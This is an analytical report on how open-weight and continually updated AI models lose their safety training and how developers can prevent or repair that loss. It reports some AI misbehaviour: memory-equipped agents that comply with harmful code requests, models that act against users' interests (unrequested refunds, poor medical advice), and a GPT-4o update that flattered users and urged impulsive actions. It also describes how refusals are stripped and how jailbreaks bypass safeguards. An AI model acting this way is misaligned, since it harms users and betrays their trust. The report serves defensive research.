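An open-weight model is one that anyone can download, run and alter. The developer can't change downloaded copies, so a repair only helps if whoever holds a copy whose safety training has eroded installs it.

Some holders have good reason to do that and others have none. The table compares four of them.

| Holder of the eroded copy | Can they detect the erosion? | Can they repair it? | Do they want to? |
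|---|---|---|---|
| Person who removed its refusals on purpose | They already know | Yes | No |
| Business that eroded it by accident | Yes, with a refusal test | Yes | Usually, once they know |
| Platform that hosts it | Yes, by testing uploads | Only by offering a repaired version | Sometimes |
| User who downloads it unaware | Yes, but they have little reason to test | Often | Depends on what they use it for |

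### Copies stripped on purpose

Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that in July 2026 more than 6,500 models on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, had tags indicating that someone had removed their safeguards.

This number is only a rough guide to the danger. It leaves out copies that people kept private or did not tag, and it may include several versions of the same model. It also doesn't measure how often people downloaded or used these models, and the exposure formula depends on use. Nor does it reflect how capable the models are, though one stripped copy of a leading model could do more harm than thousands of copies of weak ones.

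Removing refusals is cheap, costing about $1,200 for GLM-5.3, a leading open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI (Z.ai), according to Vonk (2026) in *Open weights, no brakes*. Russinovich (2026) reports in *Fool's Gold* that versions without refusals appear within days of release for nearly every popular model. The people who remove the refusals don't want them back, so recoverable safety does not make their copies safer.

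These copies can be very capable. Vonk reports that in tests at Anthropic, GLM-5.3 built a complete attack on a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for public release. Anthropic's researchers also tested GLM-5.3 with its safeguards still in place. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques bypassed those safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, whereas the same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards.

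Anthropic sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, so it has an interest in this comparison. But the UK's AI Security Institute has also found that open-weight models are close behind. In its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, two recent open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025.

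There is less evidence of actual harm. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who, more than a month after GLM-5.3's release, knew of no serious attack publicly attributed to the model. This is only mildly reassuring, because a month is a short time and attackers rarely reveal which tools they used.

Many people who use models stripped of their refusals mean no harm. A security tester may need answers that ordinary models refuse to give. One developer of a tool for removing refusals told Stokel-Walker that it merely turns a model into an "answering machine". Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, in effect replied that ready-made copies still matter. Determined criminals could strip a model themselves, but a public download gives one to people who lack the skill or patience.

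### Copies eroded by accident

Most well-intentioned developers who fine-tune a model probably don't know that it has become less safe, according to *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025).

The usual quality checks can also miss eroded safety training in models that answer spoken questions. In *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026), harmless fine-tuning raised one model's compliance with harmful requests by 53 percentage points but lowered its score on a reasoning test by only 5. Another model became less safe while its reasoning score rose slightly. Screening the training data may not help either. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) points out that harmless examples contain nothing for a toxicity filter to catch.

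Nobody seems to have counted the copies whose safety training businesses have eroded by accident. *Safety Direction Adapter* comes closest. It started from a census of open-weight models on Hugging Face with one to two billion parameters, but it chose a varied set instead of a random sample and deliberately included models trained on harmful data or stripped of refusals. Its averages also included a pretrained model that had not been trained to follow instructions. The average fall of 4.9 points in its Llama models is therefore not an estimate of how much safety ordinary fine-tuning removes.

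Latent safety is most useful to a business that has fine-tuned an open-weight model. The business has the weights, knows what data it used and can download the original model, so it can either repair its fine-tuned version or go back to the original.

The business still has to discover the problem by testing the version it plans to release, ideally more than once. Tests of someone else's model are a poor substitute. Fraser and colleagues found that safety scores varied surprisingly widely after seemingly trivial changes to the fine-tuning setup, so two businesses could train the same model on similar data and end up with different levels of safety.

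### Platforms that host eroded copies

A platform can test a model once and share the result with everyone who downloads it. Running a refusal test on each upload and on the model it came from would show how much safety had fallen. Models tagged as stripped hardly need this test, because the tag is already a warning. The test would be most useful for ordinary models whose safety has eroded without their uploaders knowing.

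If a model's lost safety behavior is easy to recover, the platform could offer a repair along with the test result. It could invite the uploader to publish a repaired version, or publish one itself if the license allows. But the platform could not tell from a low score whether the uploader had removed the refusals on purpose, and an uploader who had would decline the offer.

Platforms may not want to restrict stripped models. Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorized access or generate malicious code, but a model whose refusals have been removed was not necessarily designed for those purposes. In October 2026 the company took down a version of GLM-5.3 that its creator had marketed for cyberattacks, but it left up others with similar descriptions. It did not answer when Stokel-Walker asked why.

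### Users who download a copy unaware

Someone who downloads a fine-tuned model usually knows less about it than the person who trained it. *Safety Direction Adapter* describes organizations that must decide whether to use, block or patch a model whose supplier has not fully explained its training. Only some of the models in the study had safety notes on their pages.

A user with technical skills can run a refusal test and apply a repair that doesn't need the supplier's data. Latent safety is useful to them mainly when they can't download a safer model, such as the original, that does the job equally well.

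How much reason someone has to restore an open-weight model's refusals depends on how they use it. A company that builds a public chatbot on the model will probably want it to refuse harmful requests. A programmer who runs it on a laptop to write code gains little from refusals they will never trigger. They would care much more about emergent misalignment, because they could receive insecure code or bad advice, but restoring the refusals might not fix that.

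### Why nobody can recall a released model

People who download a model's weights can keep running it on their own computers and pass it on. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes the International AI Safety Report's point that nobody can roll back all existing copies after a public release. Released weights also send no information back to the developer, as Russinovich notes, so the developer cannot tell who has altered a copy or whether its safety training has eroded.

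A model removed from one website can be uploaded to another. After pressure from payment companies, Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned models that imitate real people. 404 Media reported in *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* that users then uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face.

Checks before release matter more for an open-weight model than for a hosted one, because people can keep using the old weights even if the developer releases a safer version. Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The weaknesses that Fasano and colleagues later found suggest that this was not enough.

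The developer can still publish a repair, such as a small set of safety examples, an add-on for the model or a new version of the weights. Businesses would then not have to design their own, and companies that make fine-tuning software could apply the repair automatically at the end of every run.

How much a published repair reduces harm depends on which copies of a model receive the harmful requests. As a hypothetical example, suppose people send 1,000 harmful requests a day to eroded copies, all of which comply equally often: 700 to copies stripped on purpose, 200 to products whose makers eroded them by accident, and 100 to copies that others downloaded without knowing they were eroded. Harmful answers would fall by 15% if half of the use in the last two groups moved to repaired copies that refuse every harmful request, and by 30% if all of it did. The reduction would be smaller if some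 people switched to a stripped copy when theirs began to refuse.

A published repair can restore a model's latent safety or supply safety from outside through an add-on. Neither kind of repair helps with copies whose holders reject it.

### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model

Developers can also make a model less dangerous when it does comply. Refusal training leaves harmful knowledge in the model, where someone can recover it. If a developer removes harmful material from the training data, the model may never learn it, and stripping the refusals then reveals much less.

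O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, aiming to keep them from learning information related to biological weapons. A keyword filter flagged documents with at least two suspicious terms, about 8% of the pretraining data. The strictest version discarded them all. A milder version ran the flagged documents from the final stage of training through a classifier and kept those classified as harmless, which cut the share discarded at that stage from about 9% to 5%. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

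The researchers measured the models' knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice biology questions used as a proxy for knowledge of biological weapons. Many of its questions are too easy to guess. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. They therefore left out questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a second test, they scored each answer separately, so a model could not compare the options. The filtered models did no better than chance on this test, and their general abilities did not fall.

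The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models what they had missed by training them for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models withstood this far better than models protected after pretraining, whose protections usually fail within a few hundred steps. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text did not restore the missing knowledge either, though it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's activations on harmful topics.

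This durability makes sense because a filtered model has to learn the knowledge for the first time, whereas a few examples can bring out knowledge that a model already has, as often happens after unlearning. The 305 million tokens were only about 0.06% as many as the model saw in its original training, so someone with more data and computing power might still overcome the protection. The test models were also small by current standards, and the questions measured factual knowledge, not the ability to carry out an attack.

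### Knowledge supplied from outside

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when they could read the relevant abstract. Adding circuit breaking largely prevented this, but none of the defenses withstood further training combined with supplied text.

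O'Brien and colleagues argue that a model adds little if a person could find and read the same document without it. This argument is more convincing for a single fact than for a long project, where a capable model might help someone find, combine and apply information from many documents.

### A partial filter on hacking data

The Chinese company Moonshot used a weaker form of filtering on a much larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. Moonshot describes the model on the Kimi blog as a version of Kimi K3 with much more training after pretraining. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot noticed the model's hacking ability rose as this later training increased. Moonshot traced the rise to security material in a general dataset and security tasks in reinforcement learning. It removed both before releasing the weights but kept ordinary coding tasks.

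Moonshot tested the resulting model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the finished program and a short hint, and had three attempts to take control. The table gives the scores reported in Constantin (2026), *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
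| Kimi K3.1 Pro, security data kept | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, security data removed | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |

Without the filter, hacking ability would have risen by 57.2 points over Kimi K3. The filter prevented 9.5 points of that increase, or about 17%. The released model is therefore far more useful to an attacker than its predecessor was. By November 2026, someone was advertising an unrestricted version on Hugging Face.

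The result is less encouraging than the one for biology, but the experiments differ in important ways. Moonshot filtered only the later training, so whatever Kimi K3 had learned about security in pretraining remained. Hacking is also closely related to programming, so a model that is very good at finding and fixing ordinary bugs may need few security examples to find exploitable ones. Facts about dangerous viruses are harder to work out from general biology. Filtering may therefore work best where harm depends on specialized facts.

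### What filtering costs and leaves out

Filtering can remove knowledge that people need for good purposes. O'Brien and colleagues found no loss on high school and college biology, but they excluded virology and medical genomics because these overlap with the filtered material. A model without this knowledge would probably be less useful to a vaccine researcher. The provider of a closed model could give trusted users access to a separate database of sensitive material, but the developer of an open-weight model has no such control over access.

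Security knowledge also helps defenders. Moonshot argues that open access lets more people check old software that rarely gets a security review, and Fasano and colleagues agree that GLM-5.3's abilities can benefit defenders. This is a reason to accept some risk, but not to assume that the benefits outweigh the risks. An attacker needs only one unpatched flaw, while defenders have to find flaws, write patches and persuade people to install them.

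Filters also make mistakes, partly because training data comes in many languages and whether a passage is harmful can depend on its context. Adding false information instead of removing true information did not work well in the biology experiments. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude rewrite scientific papers to include errors, but training on the altered papers often raised the filtered models' scores on the test of dangerous knowledge.

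Many kinds of harm, such as threatening messages and fraudulent emails, require only ordinary writing skills, which no developer would remove from a model. For such requests, it remains important that models refuse and that someone restores those refusals if they erode. Filtering also comes too late for models that developers have already released.

### Making stripped models unreliable

Russinovich, a researcher at Microsoft, tried to protect existing models by giving them a hidden behavior that appears only after someone removes their refusals. A protected model behaves almost normally until then. Afterward, it answers dangerous chemistry and biology questions fluently, but many of its answers contain an error that would make the procedure fail. In seven of the eight models tested, between 51% and 90% of the answers had such an error. The eighth model did not meet the standard Russinovich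 had set in advance.

Unlike latent safety, this defense works against someone who strips out a model's safety training, because the attack triggers it. But the model still answers, only less reliably, so some answers remain correct and repeated questioning can recover others. The defense fails if an unprotected version of the same model is already public. It could also harm people who use a stripped model for legitimate work, since nothing marks the false answers. Russinovich says the errors would need better supervision before anyone could safely release such a model.

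### Legal duties of people who modify a model

The European Union's AI Act sets duties for providers of general-purpose AI models. Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, someone who modifies a released model also becomes a provider if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, according to *General-purpose AI models* by the law firm CMS. The Commission presumes such a change when the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that trained the original.

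Eroding safety training takes far less computing power than the threshold. Even the 10,000-step attack on the filtered models used roughly one six-hundredth of it, if computing power is proportional to the number of tokens. Fine-tuning on 100 examples uses much less than that attack did.

The guidelines are less clear about small modifications that have a large effect on safety. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, when they exceed the one-third threshold. But Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) describes a case-by-case assessment, and CMS treats the threshold as a rule of thumb. On this broader reading, a regulator could argue that removing a very capable model's safeguards significantly changes its systemic risk, however little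 computing power it took.

According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), someone who became a provider in this way would have duties only for their own modification. If the original developer trains the model further, or has someone else do so on its behalf, that training counts as part of the same model's lifecycle, so the developer's existing duties continue.

These rules for model providers therefore leave out most businesses that erode a model's safety training by accident, although other parts of the Act may apply to the products they build. A threshold based on computing power is a poor way to find these businesses, since erosion takes so little of it. A requirement to publish a refusal rate with every modified model would work better. It would cost little, lead businesses to run a test they might otherwise skip, and give people a warning before they download the model. It would do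 little about people who remove safety training on purpose, many of whom already advertise that their models don't refuse.

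## Models that are updated continually

A company that hosts its own model avoids most of the obstacles that downloaded copies create. It holds the weights, decides when to release each version and usually wants the model to refuse harmful requests. If it also updates the model often, it has many chances to repair the model. The view that latent safety lowers risk is strongest under these conditions.

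### Repair before every release

If a repair takes one example and a minute or two, the company can apply it to every new version before release, without first checking whether the update eroded the model's safety training. For any erosion that the repair fixes, the detection time and the repair time in the exposure formula then both fall to zero.

Suppose a company updates its model every week, people send it 100 harmful requests a week, and a freshly repaired model complies with 1% of them. The table shows the number of harmful answers in a year under three repair schedules. In the middle column, a single update raises compliance to 20%, where it stays until the next repair. In the last column, each update raises compliance by five percentage points.

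| Repair schedule | Sudden erosion (to 20%) | Gradual erosion (5 points per update) |
|---|---|---|
| Every fourth week, just before an update | 1,040 | 702 |
| Every fourth week, just after an update | 793 | 442 |
| Every week, after the update and before release | 52 | 52 |

In the first row, the next update undoes each repair before anyone uses the repaired model. With sudden erosion, the model therefore gives 20 harmful answers every week. With gradual erosion, each repair still lowers compliance, which then rises through 6%, 11%, 16% and 21% before the next repair.

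Moving the monthly repair from just before an update to just after it costs nothing and prevents 24% to 37% of the harmful answers. The price of a repair matters much less. Even free repairs would not change the number of harmful answers under a monthly schedule, so a low price helps mainly by making weekly repairs affordable. At $10 each, 13 repairs cost $130 a year and 52 cost $520.

Weekly repair still needs a test. If the repair failed unnoticed in one week out of ten, the total under sudden erosion would rise from 52 to about 151. A short refusal test before each release would expose most such failures.

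### How erosion builds up

The evidence on successive updates looks more like gradual erosion. In *SafeAnchor*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) fine-tuned Llama-2 7B Chat on medicine, then law, then programming, with 5,000 examples for each. The model's safety score, which combines refusals, truthfulness and lack of social bias, fell from 91.4 to 78.3, then 61.5 and finally 43.6, drops of about 13, 17 and 18 points.

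Safety can also decline steadily when a model trains itself. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, studied models that invent coding tasks and learn from solving them. They tested two such models every ten steps over 200 steps of training, and the share of safe replies trended downward. One was a pretrained version of Qwen2.5, so the caution it lost probably came from pretraining.

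A test that compares each version only with the one before can miss gradual erosion. If the company accepts any update that raises compliance by no more than five points, it will accept every update in the last column of the table, even though compliance reaches 21% within a month. Comparing each version with the original model avoids this problem.

### What repeated repair can cost

Weekly repair may become less effective over time, as repair did over five alternating rounds of erosion and repair in *The Art of (Mis)alignment*. If the compliance rate left after each weekly repair starts at 1% and rises by half a percentage point every week, the model gives 715 harmful answers in a year, slightly more than with monthly repair under gradual erosion.

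Rehearsal priming adds another risk, since bad data that returns in a later update may erode safety faster than it did the first time. The same effect should make familiar refusals quicker to restore, so it isn't clear whether it raises or lowers the overall risk.

A company can keep repairs from piling up by applying each update to the unrepaired model and repairing only the copy it releases. Erosion still accumulates in the unrepaired model, so each repair must undo more of it. Alternatively, the company can start each update from the original safe model and train it on all the data collected so far, which takes longer every time.

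Repairs can also make a model worse at its tasks. *HyperSafe* tested the one-example repair on models fine-tuned for 12 different tasks. Average task accuracy fell from 69.3% to 54.0% for Llama 3 8B and from 73.0% to 66.6% for Qwen2 7B. The damage varied widely between tasks. The Llama model's score on school science questions dropped from 86.6% to 18.8%, while its score on a set of yes-or-no questions didn't change. *HyperSafe* was testing the repair as a rival to its own method, but Li and colleagues saw a similar collapse on SQL. A company that repairs every release would have to check for such damage every week.

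### Choosing safer training data

Prevention tries to avoid the cycle of erosion and repair by changing how the model learns each update. One way is to leave out the examples that do the most damage. Bach and colleagues found that examples with large gradients eroded safety most, and used this result to design a method for selecting training examples. The method first drops examples with unusually high or low training error from each batch. From the rest, it keeps the examples whose gradients are closest to the median size, enough to make up 20% of the original batch.

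Three models were trained on four tasks in a row: general instructions, mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR), averaged over the four stages.

| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Random selection | Selection by gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 36.7% | 31.1% | 10.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.2% | 31.9% | 18.3% |
| Qwen3 4B | 16.6% | 11.8% | 6.0% |

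Random selection also helped, so part of the benefit may come from training on less data. Average task performance stayed about the same or improved. Keeping the examples with the smallest gradients made the models even safer, with ASRs of 3.0% to 13.3%, but lowered task performance by 0.8 to 1.9 points.

The method needs no safety data, but it requires 51% more computation. It slows erosion without stopping it, since models updated with it still complied with harmful requests far more often than the original Qwen2.5 and Llama models. This fits Guo and colleagues' finding that even the examples that conflict least with safety can erode it.

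### Blocking movement toward unsafe behavior

A developer can block some of the changes that training makes to a model instead of changing the data. Poppi and Lukas (2026), in *A Gravitational Interpretation of Fine-Tuning Reversion*, start from the idea, much like elasticity, that later fine-tuning pulls a model back toward what it learned in the long early phases of training. They used the model's training history to define a "reversion direction" that points toward the earlier behavior.

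To test whether fine-tuning on harmless data moves a model along the reversion direction, researchers measured the cosine between that direction and the drift in the model's internal representations. A cosine of 1 means the two point the same way, and 0 means they are unrelated. The cosine was 0.43 after the first training update and 0.65 by step 20. When the researchers blocked movement along the reversion direction, the cosine after 100 steps was −0.21 instead of 0.65, and harmfulness fell from 19.0% to 8.5% with little loss of task performance.

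This is better evidence of a pull toward earlier behavior than a comparison of distances between models, because blocking the pull changed the outcome. But harmfulness was still 8.5% when the drift no longer pointed toward the earlier behavior, so other changes may matter too. Poppi and Lukas don't claim that theirs is the only direction relevant to safety.

A fixed block may also fail as training continues. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, explain why with a formula for how the parameters move early in training:

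change in parameters ≈ −t g + ½ t² H g.

Here t is the training time, g is the gradient at the start, and H describes how the gradient changes as the parameters move. Suppose a few directions matter most for safety. A developer can keep g out of these directions, so that the first term does no harm, but H g may still point along them. Movement in the sensitive directions then grows in proportion to t². Because the loss of safety grows with the square of that movement, it grows at least as fast as t⁴ early in training, so training for twice as long would do 16 times as much damage.

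The result holds only if the gradient bends toward the sensitive directions, which Springer and colleagues did not calculate because it would take too much computation. Their experiments tested other parts of the theory on models with 1.7 and 3 billion parameters. A few directions did matter far more than the rest. The researchers also scored each dataset by how far it pushed the model along those directions. With full fine-tuning, the score separated most of the risky datasets from the harmless ones, but with LoRA it did not separate them clearly.

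The fourth-power law also doesn't describe the SafeAnchor experiment, in which safety fell by similar amounts at each update. The law covers only the early part of training on one task, so this result doesn't refute it. Developers who block certain directions should still follow the practical advice based on the law and recalculate those directions as the model changes.

### Combining prevention with repair

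SafeAnchor, the method that Guo, Wu and Yiu propose, recalculates its protected directions after every update. During training, it replaces the task gradient g with

g − V Vᵀ g,

where the columns of V are the directions to which the model's safe answers are most sensitive. This removes the part of the gradient that lies along those directions, although the method relaxes the rule in layers that matter less for safety. It also penalizes changes in the model's answers to 500 safety examples.

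After each update, SafeAnchor sends the model 200 harmful requests. If the refusal rate has fallen more than 5% below that of the original model, it trains the model for another 200 steps on a mixture of safety examples and the current task's data. After the three updates to Llama-2 7B Chat, the safety score was 85.2, compared with 43.6 for ordinary fine-tuning and 64.8 for fine-tuning with safety examples mixed into the training data. Average task performance was 61.4, compared with 62.7 for ordinary fine-tuning.

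Most of the safety benefit seems to have come from prevention rather than repair. The test triggered a repair only three times across 15 updates, and each repair recovered about 2.7 points. Repairing less often also reduces the risk of harming the model's performance on its tasks.

*Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* found safety mixed up with general learning and argues that defenses built around protected directions face fundamental limits. SafeAnchor's result is compatible with that argument because the method doesn't rely on blocking alone. The small loss in task performance may even result from blocking directions that the tasks also needed.

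In the weekly example, prevention that halved gradual erosion would cut the total under monthly repair from 702 to 377, which is still far above the 52 under reliable weekly repair. Prevention would be most valuable in the weeks when a repair fails.

### Add-on repairs

TRACE, the safety patch that Li and colleagues prepare in advance, suits weekly updates because adding it to a new version takes almost no time. Even after as many as 30 passes over harmful data, at least 98.7% of the patched models' replies were safe. This is some evidence that the patch could handle erosion that builds up over many updates, but repeated passes over the same data may do different damage than training on a series of new tasks.

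A badly made patch could seriously damage a model's general abilities. When Li and colleagues left ordinary task examples out of the patch's training, the patched model repeated the same tokens, and its MMLU score fell from 68.3% to 24.7%. With the complete method, the score fell only to 68.0%. A company that adds the same patch to every version would spread any fault to all of them, so it should test a patched model thoroughly before using the patch routinely.

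*HyperSafe* doesn't change the model's weights, so its repairs can't accumulate in them. After an update, the company only has to run about 50 sample prompts through the new version to generate a safety network for it. Average task accuracy barely changed, but it fell more on a few tasks. Llama 3 8B's score on news classification, for example, fell from 94.1% to 90.6%. Safety networks generated for LoRA versions of a model also worked on fully fine-tuned versions trained for the same tasks, so they can tolerate some change in the weights.

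The table shows how much each method helped in its own experiment. The experiments used different measures, so the figures can't be used to rank the methods.

| Method | When it acts | Without it | With it | Updates in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection by gradient, Qwen2.5 7B | During training | 36.7% ASR | 10.2% ASR | 4 |
| Blocking the reversion direction | During training | 19.0% harmfulness | 8.5% harmfulness | 1 |
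| SafeAnchor, Llama-2 7B Chat | During and after training | Safety score 43.6 | Safety score 85.2 | 3 |
| TRACE, Llama 3.1 8B, 1,000 harmful examples | After training | 11% safe replies | 100% safe replies | 1 |
| HyperSafe, Llama 3 8B | When the model runs | 22.4% harmful replies | 0.1% harmful replies | 1 |

The add-ons produced the clearest results, but they were tested after only one round of fine-tuning. The tests of selection by gradient and SafeAnchor are more relevant to a model that changes every week. A company could use prevention to limit the damage from each update and an add-on to deal with the rest.

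The add-ons can supply safety from outside the model, so a company that uses them might be able to repair its model easily before every release without relying on latent safety.

### Learning stored outside the weights

An AI agent can change between releases without any training, by saving notes about past tasks and reading them later. Shao and colleagues tested this with an agent built on Qwen3-Coder 480B. The agent worked through a set of programming problems three times and summarized the strategies that had helped. When the researchers put these summaries in its prompt, its refusal rate for harmful code requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the attack success rate rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

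The agent's weights had not changed, so it kept everything its safety training had taught it. It still complied with a fifth of the harmful requests, which strongly supports the view that latent safety protects no one while behavior has shifted. Restoring the original weights would achieve nothing, but deleting the notes should bring the refusals back immediately. The agent would then also lose the strategies it had learned.

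Memory can also lead an agent to serve users badly when their requests are harmless. In another experiment, Shao and colleagues gave seven leading models records of past actions and the feedback on them. In more than 60% of cases, models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose an action that had earned good feedback before but went against the interests of the user or the business. For example, a customer service agent might offer refunds that nobody had requested. One medical agent told a user who had been shot to breathe deeply. A refusal test would miss all such cases, but the researchers wrote the records by hand, so the figure doesn't show how often these cases arise in ordinary use.

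*MemEvoBench* (2026), a set of tests for this kind of drift, describes how attackers can make the problem worse by disguising harmful experiences as successes, which the agent then keeps and reuses. Agents may also save software tools that they have written or downloaded, and repairing the model would leave those tools in place. Shao and colleagues found that agents created and reused tools with possible security flaws in more than 76% of cases.

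A release schedule offers little protection here because an agent's memory can change after every task, and two customers' agents may remember different things. The company has to test agents with their memories loaded, and repeat the tests while the agents are in use. How quickly it detects a problem then matters again, even if it repairs the weights before every release.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

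OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update in April 2025 shows how long detection and rollback can take at a large company. The update made ChatGPT sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, feedback and internal monitoring had made the problem clear. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the effects quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI thus detected the problem about three days after the release began and completed the rollback about two days later. At the time, 500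 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

Several tests before release had not detected the problem. Results from the automated tests of behavior generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release focused mostly on harm by malicious users, and none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results.

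Part of the cause was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy. This resembles relapse, though training on the ratings may also have made the model flatter users more than it ever had before.

Routinely repairing the model's refusals before release would not have helped, because its main fault was not that it answered harmful requests. Repair before release avoids the delay of detecting a problem only if the repair addresses that problem, and OpenAI had no standard test for this one. OpenAI also didn't need to recover good behavior from the faulty model, since it still had the previous version. Changing the system prompt may have drawn on good behavior that the update had left intact, but it was a stopgap until OpenAI rolled back the update.

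OpenAI has since said it will add sycophancy tests to its release process and let behavior problems block a launch even when user trials look good. If such a test had stopped the April update, it would have prevented all five days of exposure, whereas an instant rollback on Sunday would have prevented only about two.
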